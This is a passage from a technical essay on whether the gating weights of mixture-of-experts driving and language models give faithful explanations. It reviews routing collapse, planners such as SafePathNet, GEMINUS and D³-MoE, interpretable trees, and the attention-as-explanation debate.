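*Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (He, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) studies mixtures in reinforcement learning for simulated control tasks rather than driving. The paper proves that for every setting where a single policy's training can settle, a mixture has a set of corresponding settings. For example, if the mixture consists of identical copies of the single policy, their weights can take any values.

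The paper's experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. On 57 benchmark tasks, mixtures of five policies mostly did about as well as a single policy, with clearer gains on some robot-arm tasks. In a sample run on a task where a car has to gain momentum to climb a hill, the mixture's combined curve soon had only one peak when the car was rewarded steadily for progress, so a list of five weights would have described what was in effect one behaviour. In a simpler problem with two good actions, trained mixtures kept two peaks more often when training gave more reward for randomness. The number of behaviours a list of weights represents can therefore depend on a setting that developers chose for another reason.

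### Gates that favour a few candidates

A gate can also stop using most of its candidates, which is called routing collapse. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* describes how this collapse reinforces itself. The candidates that the gate selects get more training and improve faster, so the gate selects them more often, while the others remain undertrained. A developer who planned for eight kinds of driving may end up with two that work.

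The usual remedy is an extra training term that penalises uneven use. In the form that the survey gives, it is

*L* = α*N* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of candidates, *f*ᵢ is the share of selections that go to candidate *i*, *P*ᵢ is its average weight over a batch of training examples, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The term is smallest when every candidate has an equal share.

Some kinds of driving are more common than others. Suppose that 80% of the recordings show cruising, 15% following and 5% stopping, and that the gate always gives the right candidate all the weight. Leaving out α, the penalty is 3 × (0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05²), or about 2, while perfectly even use would give 1. The gate can reduce the penalty only by sending some cruising scenes to "follow" or "stop". Because the penalty is computed from weights averaged over many scenes, the gate can do this without making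 the weights in any single scene more even. It could give "stop" 100% on certain stretches of open road. That candidate would then learn to cruise there, and a passenger who saw the display would look for a hazard that wasn't there.

The survey's reasons for balancing are that it gives every candidate enough training examples and spreads the computing work across processors. Too large an α makes the model perform worse, and too small an α leaves the imbalance in place, so developers tune α for performance rather than to make the weights meaningful to a passenger.

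Builders of driving systems have made opposite choices here. Feng, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *ARTEMIS*, left the term out because they thought it could stop candidates from specialising when the data are uneven. Theirs were: over 50,000 examples with a command to go straight, over 20,000 with a command to turn left and fewer than 10,000 with a command to turn right. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Knowledge-Driven Diffusion Policy for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Based on Expert Routing*, put it in, because without it the gate often came to favour a small subset. (Their printed training procedure gives the term the opposite sign from their equation, which would push the gate towards fewer candidates. It is probably a misprint.)

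Even with balancing, several candidates can learn the same things. Some designs, including the ARTEMIS planner, therefore add a shared expert, a network that handles what all scenes have in common. It contributes to the output whichever candidates the gate selects, so a list of the gate's choices leaves it out, much as the 2020 model's list leaves out the context term.

### Making the car follow one candidate

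The most direct way to check a candidate policy's name is to let that policy drive alone. Pini and colleagues did this in 2022 with SafePathNet, a planner they also ran on public roads in Palo Alto.

SafePathNet takes in a map, the route, the state of the traffic lights, and the positions of other road users. It proposes ten plans for its own car, each covering 4.5 seconds, and gives each one a probability. It also predicts five possible futures, with probabilities, for every other road user. Pini and colleagues trained it on 270 hours of driving, without assigning any of the ten candidates a speciality. For each recorded moment, training selects one plan, mainly the one closest to what the car really did, with some preference for plans that already have a high probability. Training corrects only that plan's path, and the probability head (the part of the network that outputs the probabilities)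 learns to give that plan a higher probability. The other nine paths are left uncorrected, so the candidates can remain different.

When driving, the planner can simply follow the most probable plan. The safer version compares each plan with the most probable future of every other road user, looks for overlaps between the vehicles' outlines, and chooses the plan with the lowest cost:

*c*ᵢ = −*p*ᵢ − α*t*ᵢ

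Here *p*ᵢ is the plan's probability and *t*ᵢ is the time step of its first predicted collision (presumably the end of the forecast if there is no collision). If α is 0.05, a plan with a probability of 60% that leads to a collision at step 12 has a cost of −1.2. A plan with a probability of 10% that stays clear for all 30 steps has a cost of −1.6, so the car follows the less probable plan.

To test the candidates singly, Pini and colleagues ignored the probabilities and the collision check and made the simulated car follow the same candidate throughout. They plotted how far it ran ahead of the recorded car or fell behind it. The ten candidates ranged from fast and aggressive to slow and passive. This is good evidence for names like "aggressive" and "passive", because it shows how each candidate drives when its earlier actions affect the situations it faces. It is weaker evidence about behavior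 in traffic, since the other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. The candidates had come to differ mostly in speed and acceleration, so the names "cruise", "follow" and "stop" would have fit them poorly, even if a developer had expected those behaviors.

Pini and colleagues also trained versions without the probability head and versions with a single plan. The figures are events per 1,000 simulated miles, such as contacts, close calls and departures from the route, averaged over five training runs:

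| Version | Most probable plan | With collision check |
|---|---|---|
| Ten plans, trained probabilities | 300 | 183 |
| Ten plans, no probability head | 571 | 359 |
| One plan | 298 | 298 |

(Replaying the recorded drives gives about 100 events, because errors in the recorded positions make some vehicles appear to overlap.)

Without the trained probabilities, the number of events nearly doubled, although the result varied a lot between runs. The best of the ten plans was about twice as close to the recorded path as before, so the plans had not become worse, but the planner no longer had a sound basis for picking the best one. The trained probabilities therefore carried information about which plan suited the scene.

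The last row makes it harder to read the candidates as separate driving skills. With no collision check, ten plans and a trained gate did no better than one plan. Pini and colleagues conclude that several plans help under both ways of choosing, but their event counts show a benefit only when the collision check can reject some plans. In that case, the probabilities alone no longer explain the choice. In the separate, more realistic simulation that included the planner with the hand-written fallback, SafePathNet with the check had 44 contacts per 1,000 miles, about as few as that planner, and only 69 cases of excessive braking.

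### Evidence from unlabelled candidates since 2022

The ARTEMIS planner builds a four-second path one point at a time. At each point, the gate picks two of five unlabelled candidates and blends their outputs. Feng and colleagues ran the planner with each candidate alone and scored the plans on NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates short plans out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress. The five candidates scored 83.4, 86.2, 81.9, 85.1 and 85.4, and the full planner scored 87.0.

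Feng and colleagues take these scores as a sign that training used the candidates evenly. The scores are at least as good a sign that the candidates can stand in for each other, since a policy that could only turn left could not score 85 on a varied set of scenes. There are exceptions, such as a roundabout the paper illustrates where four candidates head in the wrong direction, one follows the road round, and the final path mostly follows that one. But across the whole benchmark, each candidate is closer to a general driving policy with some strengths than to a specialist, so a short name for it would mislead. Adding more candidates didn't make their roles more distinct either. With ten, the score fell to 85.5, which Feng and colleagues attribute to thinly spread training data and overlapping functions.

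Xu and colleagues recorded when the gate used each of its eight candidates in simulated traffic. Candidate 3 was active through most of a motorway merge, candidates 1 and 5 became active as vehicles met at a junction, and candidate 6 spiked as the car entered and left a roundabout. They link candidate 3 to keeping a gap and candidate 6 to precise steering, but decline to give any candidate a fixed label.

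That caution is sensible, because activation patterns describe only how the gate weights the candidates. Candidate 6 might steer especially precisely in roundabouts, or it might do there what candidate 5 would have done. Finding out would require letting candidate 5 drive the roundabout, and Xu and colleagues report no test that fixes or removes a single candidate. They did compare the full policy with versions without a mixture, which drove less well, but that comparison tests whether the mixture helps, not what each candidate does.

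Their candidates are also hard to name because of how the model produces actions. It is a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in 100 steps to produce a short sequence of steering and throttle commands. Each candidate only estimates the noise to remove at a given step and never proposes a finished action. The gate can choose differently at every step, so one moment of driving can involve 100 lists of weights. Xu and colleagues cite DriveMoE (2025) in saying that earlier driving mixtures often tie each candidate to one task, whereas their own candidates are reusable.

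### Do labels settle the names?

Much of this trouble comes from training without labels, so developers could train with them instead. If they train the "Merging" policy on merging scenes, nobody has to guess what it stands for, and retraining can't switch its name with another policy's.

The GEMINUS planner is a good test of this reply. Wan and colleagues trained each specialised candidate only on scenes with its label and trained the gate to predict the label. They then measured which candidate the planner used in recorded scenes of each type that it had not seen in training:

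| Scene label | Matching candidate used | Candidate used most |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 91.0% | Overtaking |
| Traffic Sign | 85.3% | Traffic Sign |
| Emergency Brake | 52.3% | Emergency Brake |
| Merging | 32.4% | Traffic Sign (54.4%) |
| Give Way | 2.2% | Overtaking (61.7%) |

In scenes where the car should give way, the list would usually have shown "Overtaking". Across all scenes, the gate used the Give Way candidate only 0.23% of the time, even though labels had fixed that candidate's name.

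Wan and colleagues give two reasons. Give Way scenes made up only 3.2% of the training data, and the planner has only a front camera, so it can't see a vehicle approaching from behind. The merging figure, unlike the Give Way figure, is partly an artefact, because some scenes count as both Merging and Traffic Sign, and either candidate is a reasonable choice in those scenes.

Even when the gate picks the matching candidate, the label describes the scenes that candidate learned from, which contain more than one kind of driving. A training clip covers about 150 metres, and Wan and colleagues note that a single overtaking scene can include commands to turn left, go straight and turn right. The "Overtaking" candidate has therefore learned to pull out, pass, pull back in, and drive normally before and after. If the display shows "Overtaking" while the car slows down behind a cyclist, the candidate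 may be working as trained.

A candidate's label also doesn't guarantee that it can drive the scenes it is named for. In simulated driving, GEMINUS succeeded on 40% of the Give Way tests, the same rate as an older single-policy planner, even though its gate had hardly ever picked the Give Way candidate in the recordings. It succeeded on only 11% of the merging tests, despite having a candidate called "Merging". These results don't show whether the gate chose the wrong candidate or the candidate drove badly. Running each candidate alone on the scenes that match its name would help distinguish the two, but Wan and colleagues compare the candidates' paths in only two illustrated scenes.

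*D³-MoE* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels motion instead of scenes. For each recorded path, it calculates the average speed and acceleration, and separately the change of heading and the largest sideways shift. A clustering algorithm sorts these values into three groups for speed control, named braking, cruising and accelerating, and five for steering, from sharp left to sharp right. The labels are soft, so a path between two groups belongs partly to each. The gate learns to predict the labels from the scene, and during driving it picks one candidate policy for speed and one for steering.

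These names are easier to check because they describe what a candidate should do rather than where. Feng and colleagues scored each of the 15 possible fixed pairs on NAVSIM. The best pair reached 76.1 and the worst 22.2, compared with 88.2 when the gate chose the pair. Single candidates could nearly replace the gate in the ARTEMIS planner, but no fixed pair could here, so these candidates clearly do different things.

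The scores alone don't show that each candidate policy does what its name says, because they are listed by number and the numbers don't obviously match the names. Most driving is fairly straight, so the "straight" steering candidate would probably score well. It is third of five in the paper's lists, but number 3 scored worse than numbers 2 and 4 with every speed candidate. Perhaps the clustering numbered the candidates in a different order. The paper checks the names themselves with a drawing of all 15 pairs at one intersection, where the paths match the names.

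The candidates aren't fully separate either. The speed candidate takes the internal features of the active steering candidate as input. Both also depend on a style setting (normal, aggressive or conservative), so "cruising" behaviour may differ between the aggressive and conservative styles.

The labels improved the driving a little. The full model scored 88.2, compared with 86.9 for a version whose gate trained without the labels and 87.8 for a version with no separate candidates. Developers who add named candidates in this way benefit mostly from control and readability, so the accuracy of the names matters more than it would if the candidates also made the driving much better.

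But names that are easier to check in this way explain less. A high weight on "braking" means that recorded drivers in similar scenes mostly went on to make the kind of movement that the developers call braking. If the candidate then brakes, the name is correct, but a passenger who asks why the car braked learns only that it selected its braking policy. "Give Way" would have been a better answer because it at least suggests another vehicle, but the GEMINUS gate got that name wrong almost every time.

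## Why the network gave those weights

The car braked because the gate gave "stop" a high weight, and something in the scene made that weight high. An engineer can log every number in the gate's calculation and still not know what it was.

### From a scene to percentages

The calculation usually has three steps. A network first turns the camera image, the speed and the route command into hidden features, often several hundred of them. The gate then computes a raw score for each candidate, typically by multiplying every feature by a trained value and adding up the products. Finally, a function called a softmax turns the scores *s*ₖ into weights:

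αₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to one. If cruise, follow and stop score 2.10, 1.98 and 1.00, the exponentials are 8.17, 7.24 and 2.72, and the weights are 45%, 40% and 15%.

The ratio of two weights is exp(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ), so only the differences between scores matter. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing:

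| | Cruise | Follow | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in scene A | 12.10 | 11.98 | 11.00 |
| Scores in scene B | −7.90 | −8.02 | −9.00 |
| Weights in both scenes | 45% | 40% | 15% |

Suppose a score measures how well a candidate suits the scene. Then scene A is an easy stretch of road where any of the three candidates would do, and scene B might be a flooded underpass that none of them can handle, but the dashboard looks the same in both.

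Displaying the raw scores wouldn't fix this. Imitation training uses the scores only through the weights, so it doesn't constrain the scores' overall level, and a score of 12 need not mean "suitable". A developer who wants to know whether any candidate suits the scene has to train a separate output for that.

The uncertainty check in the GEMINUS planner has the same limitation because it uses only the weights. It would give 0.92 in both scenes and hand over to the Global Expert each time. But if the scores in the underpass were −5, −9 and −9, cruise would have 96% of the weight and the uncertainty would be about 0.16, so cruise would stay in control and drive into the water.

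### What "stop 80%" responds to

Suppose cruise and follow both score 0, and stop scores 0 plus whatever the gate adds for cues in the scene. To reach 80%, stop needs a score of about 2.08. A pedestrian is at the kerb, a bus shelter casts a shadow across the lane, and the car is moving slowly. Here are four gates that would all show "stop 80%", and what each would show if the pedestrian walked away:

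| What the gate adds to stop's score | Weight now | Weight without the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 2.08 for the pedestrian | 80% | 33% |
| 2.08 for the shadow | 80% | 80% |
| 2.08 for the low speed | 80% | 80% |
| 0.69 for each of the three | 80% | 67% |

In this toy gate, the engineer could read off what each feature added to each score. A trained network may have no single feature that stands for a pedestrian. One feature might rise for pedestrians, lamp posts and vertical edges in general, and hundreds of features feed into each score. The labels used to train a gate, as in D³-MoE, specify which candidate it should favour but not which part of the scene it should use to choose.

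### The right weights from the wrong cue

Imitation learning is prone to picking up such cues because recordings contain many things that accompany braking without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes the car's dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can imitate the recordings very well by braking when the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light stays off until the car is already braking. A network without the dashboard in view does better, although it has less information.

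"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested this by giving networks the previous action as an input in simulated control tasks and Atari games. The networks imitated the recordings well but earned less reward when they had to act for themselves. The paper proposed training one network that could work with many subsets of the inputs, then finding the right subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert. More recordings of the same kind don't help, since the brake light and the braking go together in all of them.

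In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, Santana and colleagues found a version of this in driving and called it the inertia problem. In recorded driving, a car that is stationary is usually still stationary a moment later. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded ten times a second, and then takes one second to pull away. A network that always stays put at very low speed matches the driver in 300 of the 310 frames. When that network drives, it may never start again after stopping at a red light.

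A gate that takes in the car's speed can learn the same shortcut. It would show "stop 80%" throughout a red light, which is the right weight, and a passenger would assume the gate was responding to the light. But the gate would be favoring "stop" because the car was already stationary, and that weight would keep the car stationary. The passenger would discover this only when the light turned green and the car didn't move. Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training their network to predict the car's speed from the image, which pushes it to use visual signs of whether traffic is moving. The 2020 situational model also has a speed-prediction term, though its gate still receives the speed directly.

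The problem persists in planners trained on nuScenes, a widely used set of real city recordings. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), Li, Yu and colleagues found that these planners relied mainly on the car's own motion when they had access to it and made little use of the cameras. Closed-loop testing exposes shortcuts that ruin the driving, such as one that keeps a stopped car from restarting, but not reliance on a cue that happens to work on every test route. In *SMOSE* (2025), Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues add that explanations fitted after training can make this worse by persuading observers that a policy picks the right actions for the right reasons when it does not.

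### Gates that people can read

One response is to build a gate simple enough to read. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree called an Interpretable Continuous Control Tree. Each step in the tree compares one measured quantity with a threshold, such as whether the gap to the car in front is under 8 m. The results lead to one leaf, which holds a small formula for the action, such as "acceleration = 0.5 × gap − 2". (Both examples are invented.) Each leaf is in effect a candidate policy, and the chosen one has a weight of 100%. The comparisons that led to that leaf fully explain why it was chosen, and with 16 leaves there are four of them.

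Yes/no questions are hard to train because neural networks learn through small adjustments, which usually don't change the answer to a yes/no question. Earlier researchers trained a soft tree, in which every node uses all the inputs and sends the decision partly left and partly right, and then hardened it after training. In a lane-keeping task, one such tree scored 465 before hardening and −43,526 after.

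Paleja and colleagues instead harden the tree at every step of training, so the tree that people read is the same one that learned to drive. Each node uses only the input with the largest trained value and sends the decision entirely down one branch, but the training method computes its adjustments as if the node were soft. In their example, a node has inputs 2 and 3, trained values 2 and 1, and an offset of 1. It keeps the first input, computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and goes left because the result is positive. The node's rule is therefore "go left if the first input is above 0.5".

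These are the average rewards on four simulated driving tasks, with the number of trained values in brackets:

| Task | Tree, two inputs per leaf formula | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 458.5 (125) | 478.2 (69,377) |
| Single-lane ring road | 121.9 (125) | 121.7 (77,569) |
| Multi-lane ring road | 1,280.4 (205) | 1,011.9 (83,458) |
| Figure-of-eight road | 1,088.6 (125) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |

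On these tasks, policies could be made readable with very little loss of performance. The paper's headline gain of 33% on the multi-lane ring is less impressive than it sounds, because it matches the best tree's lead over the average of three neural networks, one of which had only 221 trained values. The best of the three scored 1,239.5, about 3% below the best tree.

For lane keeping, the trees' input was 12 numbers, including the car's sideways position, heading and speed. For the other tasks, it was the position and speed of every vehicle. None of the trees used camera images. Paleja and colleagues also ran a tree in a demonstration with 14 small robots on a figure-of-eight course, while a screen highlighted the path through the tree. They expect harder environments to need larger trees, which people would struggle to follow. As of 2022, they had not tested whether users could follow the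 existing ones.

A readable tree can still learn a wrong cue. If it learned the inertia shortcut, it would contain a rule like "if own speed is below 0.5 m/s, stay stopped". But an engineer could read the tree, find that rule, and change the threshold.

The SMOSE controller keeps the gate and the candidates but makes them all linear. For each of eight candidates, the gate multiplies each measured quantity by a trained value and adds the products to get a score. It then picks the candidate with the highest score, so a reader can work out what would have changed the choice. Each candidate also computes its action by multiplying the measured quantities by trained values and adding the products.

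Take the simulated robot arm that Vincze and colleagues describe in detail, which has to bring its fingertip to a target. With *y* for the target's vertical coordinate, and Δ*x* and Δ*y* for the fingertip's coordinates minus the target's, two of the scores are roughly

*S*₄ = 4.1*y* + 2.1Δ*x* − 6.0Δ*y*

*S*₈ = −2.6*y* + 10.3Δ*y*

If *y* is 0.1, Δ*x* is 0 and Δ*y* is 0.1, candidate 8 scores 0.77 and candidate 4 scores −0.19. The other six fall in between or below, so candidate 8 moves the arm. As the fingertip comes down towards the target, *S*₈ falls and *S*₄ rises, and candidate 4 takes over when Δ*y* drops below about 0.04. (The printed scores leave out small terms, so the true switching point may differ a little.)

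Even here, working out a candidate's purpose involves some guesswork. Vincze and colleagues note that candidate 3 mostly pushes the arm away from the target, and suggest that this "likely builds momentum" for the candidates that follow. The values also need careful reading, because two of candidate 2's values have opposite signs in the paper's diagram and in the equation in its text.

To make the gate easier to understand, they also fit a small decision tree for each candidate that predicts whether the gate would choose that candidate. These trees are fitted afterwards, so their predictions can be wrong, but a reader in doubt can check them against the gate's own values.

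SMOSE's linearity hurts its performance more on some tasks than on others. It beat earlier readable controllers on five of six simulated robot tasks, none of which involved driving. It scored close to a large neural network on a simulated walker (4,224 against 4,358) but well below one on a running robot (7,310 against 11,809). On a swimming robot it scored 45, while two earlier readable methods reached about 280.

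One of the controllers that SMOSE beat allows a different kind of explanation for its weights. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) tie each candidate to a prototypical state from recorded runs and give it more weight when the current state is close to that prototype. On a car, the explanation could be "this moment is most like that recorded one". That would be easy to show a passenger, but its value depends on how the controller measures closeness. Two moments might count as close because the car was going at the same speed in both. The controller also scored much lower than SMOSE on the walker, at about 775 with 40 candidates, a figure that Vincze and colleagues read off a graph.

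Schier, Schubert and Rosenhahn restrict the input to each candidate policy and leave the gate unchanged. Their 2025 design splits the observation into parts, each with its own policy, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Greater Transparency*, a summary from their research institute, L3S. In one task, a car has to turn left across a junction without traffic lights, and each vehicle at the junction has its own candidate, a bell curve over the car's steering and acceleration. If the braking comes from the candidate assigned to an oncoming van, an engineer at least knows that this candidate wasn't reacting to a cyclist.

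This narrows down the reason for a candidate's proposal more than the reason for its weight. If the weights depend on the whole scene, the van's candidate could still have got 70% because of the cyclist. Jacovi and Goldberg described a similar problem, in which a dominant selector's decision can depend on words it never passes on. Myopia could also make some judgements harder, since a candidate that sees only one van can't determine whether the car fits between two. According to L3S, the mixtures perform about as well as standard policies, and sometimes better, in scenarios that include driving. But the design needs something else to divide the scene into vehicles first.

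### When the gate reads camera images

Many driving gates have no such help. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* describes one that takes input from three cameras and a laser scanner. A single colour image of 800 by 600 pixels contains 1.44 million values. A decision tree could test whether the red value of one pixel is above 91, and anyone could read that test, but they would learn nothing from it about pedestrians.

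An engineer might record the weights from a gating network that takes images as input, then fit a decision tree to predict those weights from a few measured quantities, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian. Suppose the tree gives "stop" most of the weight when a pedestrian is within 10 m, and it matches the network in 95% of recorded scenes. If pedestrians in the recordings mostly stood at bus stops, the network may still be responding to the shadows of bus shelters. The tree can't reveal this because shadows aren't among its inputs.

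Alternatively, one network can measure distances and speeds from the image, and a readable gate, such as a decision tree, can work only from those measurements. CW-Net, which passes a planner's decision through named concepts, follows a similar idea. The tree then accurately explains the gate's choice, but not the measurements behind it. If the first network misses a child, the tree's explanation will be "no pedestrian within 30 m, so cruise". This is why the gate chose cruise, but an investigator still has to find out why the network missed the child.

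Showing how the network represents the scene doesn't explain why it gave those weights either. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a policy that drives from camera and laser images, together with a learned model that draws an overhead map of the scene. An engineer can check the map to see whether the system registered another car, but according to the paper, the map gives no insight into how the policy makes its decisions. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add training terms that make the network's internal feature maps sparse and local, so that fewer parts of the image stand out. In a gate, that could rule out a shadow on the far side of the road, but it would be less useful for a shadow at the pedestrian's feet.

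### Describing an unreadable gate in words

Researchers studying language models have tried another approach, which is to describe the gate's behaviour without changing the gate. Many language models contain mixtures of experts, in which a gate picks a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word) using the same softmax as above. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) presents a method for describing those choices in words.

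The method first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal numbers into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any token. These features are easier to name than the original numbers. For each expert, the method then picks the 45 features whose removal is estimated to most affect whether the gate chooses that expert. A language model reads passages in which one of these features is active, some where the gate chose the expert and some where it did not, and describes when the gate chooses that expert.

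The scoring is the part most relevant to cars. A second language model gets the description and 100 new passages, 15 of which contain tokens that went to the expert, and has to pick out those 15. The score, called F1, combines the share of its picks that are correct with the share of the 15 that it finds. Picking every passage would score 0.26. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the descriptions scored 0.49, against 0.30 for lists of each expert's most frequent tokens. On a smaller model, the scores were 0.60 and 0.34.

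So the descriptions are informative, but 0.49 is a modest score. In one version of the method on gpt-oss-20b, the second model found 64% of the passages it should have, and only 47% of its picks were correct. If a car's display explained "stop" this well, more than half of a passenger's predictions of "stop" based on it would be false alarms.

The weights are hard to interpret partly because a single expert can cover unrelated subjects. One responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted each expert and grouped them by meaning. On average, an expert's features fell into about 11 groups, compared with one for an expert with a single subject and about 17 for random assignment. They suggest that unrelated subjects can share an expert with little downside because they rarely come up together. They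 also suspect that the penalty for uneven use contributes. When a small batch of training text is mostly about one subject, the penalty pushes the gate to spread that subject over many experts. A driving model trained on small batches from one kind of road could come under the same pressure, and its "stop" expert might then respond to gentle left-hand bends as well as red lights.

Lasy and colleagues tested only language models, with up to about 20 billion parameters, and their method works less well where the autoencoder reproduces the model's internal numbers less accurately. For a gate that takes camera images as input, an engineer would need an autoencoder trained on driving features and a second model that could evaluate scenes rather than text. The test scenes would also need to include some with a pedestrian but no bus shelter, or a shelter but no pedestrian. Otherwise, the explanation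 "chosen when a pedestrian is near the kerb" would score just as highly for a gate that responds to bus shelters.

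## What tests of attention and routing weights have found

Since 2019, natural language processing researchers have tested weights as explanations by changing them and checking whether the model's output changes too. They began with attention weights, which work much like the weights a gate gives to candidate policies.

In a text classifier with attention, an encoder network turns each word into a list of numbers. The attention layer scores the words, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, multiplies each word's list by its weight, and adds the results. The rest of the classifier computes the decision from that sum. Researchers often displayed the weights as coloured highlights and presented the darkest words as the reason for the decision.

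### The case against attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a decision, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the decision. They mainly tested models with a recurrent encoder, which reads the whole text in both directions, so the numbers representing each word also contain information from the words around it.

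Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how much the output would change after a tiny change to a word. The other came from deleting each word in turn and rerunning the model. On a scale where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones, the attention rankings for film reviews scored about 0.37 against gradients and 0.30 against deletion. Agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 when a simpler encoder, which processed each word separately, replaced the recurrent one. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder had lowered agreement because it spreads information between words before the attention layer weights them.

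They then changed only the weights. Shuffling them among the words often barely changed the output, even when one word had most of the weight. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the output was the same. There were exceptions, such as hospital records of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few telling words determined it.

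Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test that is closer to the case of a list of policy weights. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the items that the attention layer adds up, regardless of what the encoder had already done to the words. They set one item's weight to zero, scaled up the others, and recomputed the decision, as the worked example did with cruise, follow and stop. Some of their models weighted whole sentences, typically ten or fewer, so the lists were short.

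Serrano and Smith found that removing the top-weighted sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the test texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. They also removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder, ranking by gradients changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by weights did. In models with no encoder, the weights did about as well as gradients or better.

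### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding that attention weights agree poorly with other measures, but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for substitutes separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Many sets of weights would also give the same output, because the classifier outputs a single number while an average film review in the data has 179 words, each with its own weight.

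Likewise, for the braking car, "cruise 85%, follow 0%, stop 15%" would give the same blend as the list on the dashboard. The dashboard's list is still true, since the gate did compute the weights it shows.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the first, they trained models with equal weights on every word, which made almost no difference on two news datasets (on one, the score fell from 0.964 to 0.960). They excluded both datasets because weights that a model doesn't need can't explain much. They also retrained the normal model from eight random starts to see how much the weights varied with the starting point alone. For one class of hospital records, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's substitute weights looked less remarkable.

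Next, they successfully trained a complete second model to match the first model's outputs while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.905 against the original's 0.902, and the average distance between their attention weights was 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

Finally, they gave fixed weights to a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation, and measured how well it learned with them:

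| Weights given to the simple classifier | Film reviews | Diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The scores are F1, as in the RouterInterp tests. The original weights were the most useful on both datasets, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that they contain real information about which words matter. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the weights explain a particular decision. The model trained to differ also used its own weights to compute its decisions, even if those weights were useless to another classifier. How informative weights are about a task is therefore a separate question from how well they explain what one model did.

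### What the dispute settled about "explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed with Jain and Wallace that attention weights often differ from other measures of importance, and that a model can reach the same outputs with very different weights. The two pairs disagreed about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention provides one possible explanation, and that Jain and Wallace had required it to be the only one. Having several explanations is not a problem if each only has to be plausible. But Wiegreffe and Pinter think their own results should make researchers cautious if they need the one faithful account of how the inputs led to the output.

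*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the main papers all used "explanation" in the narrow sense of identifying the inputs most responsible for a prediction. Other methods, such as gradients, exist for exactly that purpose, so using attention instead needs a justification. Displaying policy weights needs a similar one. In a blending controller, a weight of 0.15 on the stop policy means by construction that the controller multiplied that policy's proposal by 0.15, and no experiment is needed to show it. Whether the stop policy made the car brake depends on what would have happened without it, which an engineer can test directly by removing the policy.

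Whether attention weights match other importance measures can also depend on the task. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a study in which they matched when a model compared two texts but not when it classified a single text.

Another reason for caution, identified by Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, is that the weights can themselves carry information to the rest of the model. A gate in a car could do this, like Jacovi and Goldberg's dominant selector. Suppose cruise always proposes +0.3 and stop always proposes −0.9. The gate can then produce any command in between by setting the weights. Giving stop 50% produces −0.3, so the weight encodes moderate braking, although the stop policy hasn't responded to anything on the road.

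### Removing experts from language models

A mixture-of-experts language model is a closer relative of a driving mixture than an attention layer is, since its gates weight whole networks. Engineers who want a smaller model often delete the experts that look least important on some statistic of the gate's behaviour. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict what happens when an expert is removed. They used three models:

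| Model | Layers | Experts chosen per token | Always-active shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 8 of 64 | 0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 24 | 4 of 60 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 6 of 64 | 2 |

They computed four statistics for each expert over a large body of text: how often the gate chose it, the average size of its output, how much its output varied, and its average weight when chosen. They then sampled 200 positions in the text for each statistic at each of five layers. At each position, they ranked the experts the gate had chosen by that statistic, replaced the highest-ranked expert's output with zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They did the same with the lowest-ranked expert. If the statistic indicates how much an expert matters, removing the highest-ranked one should usually worsen the prediction more.

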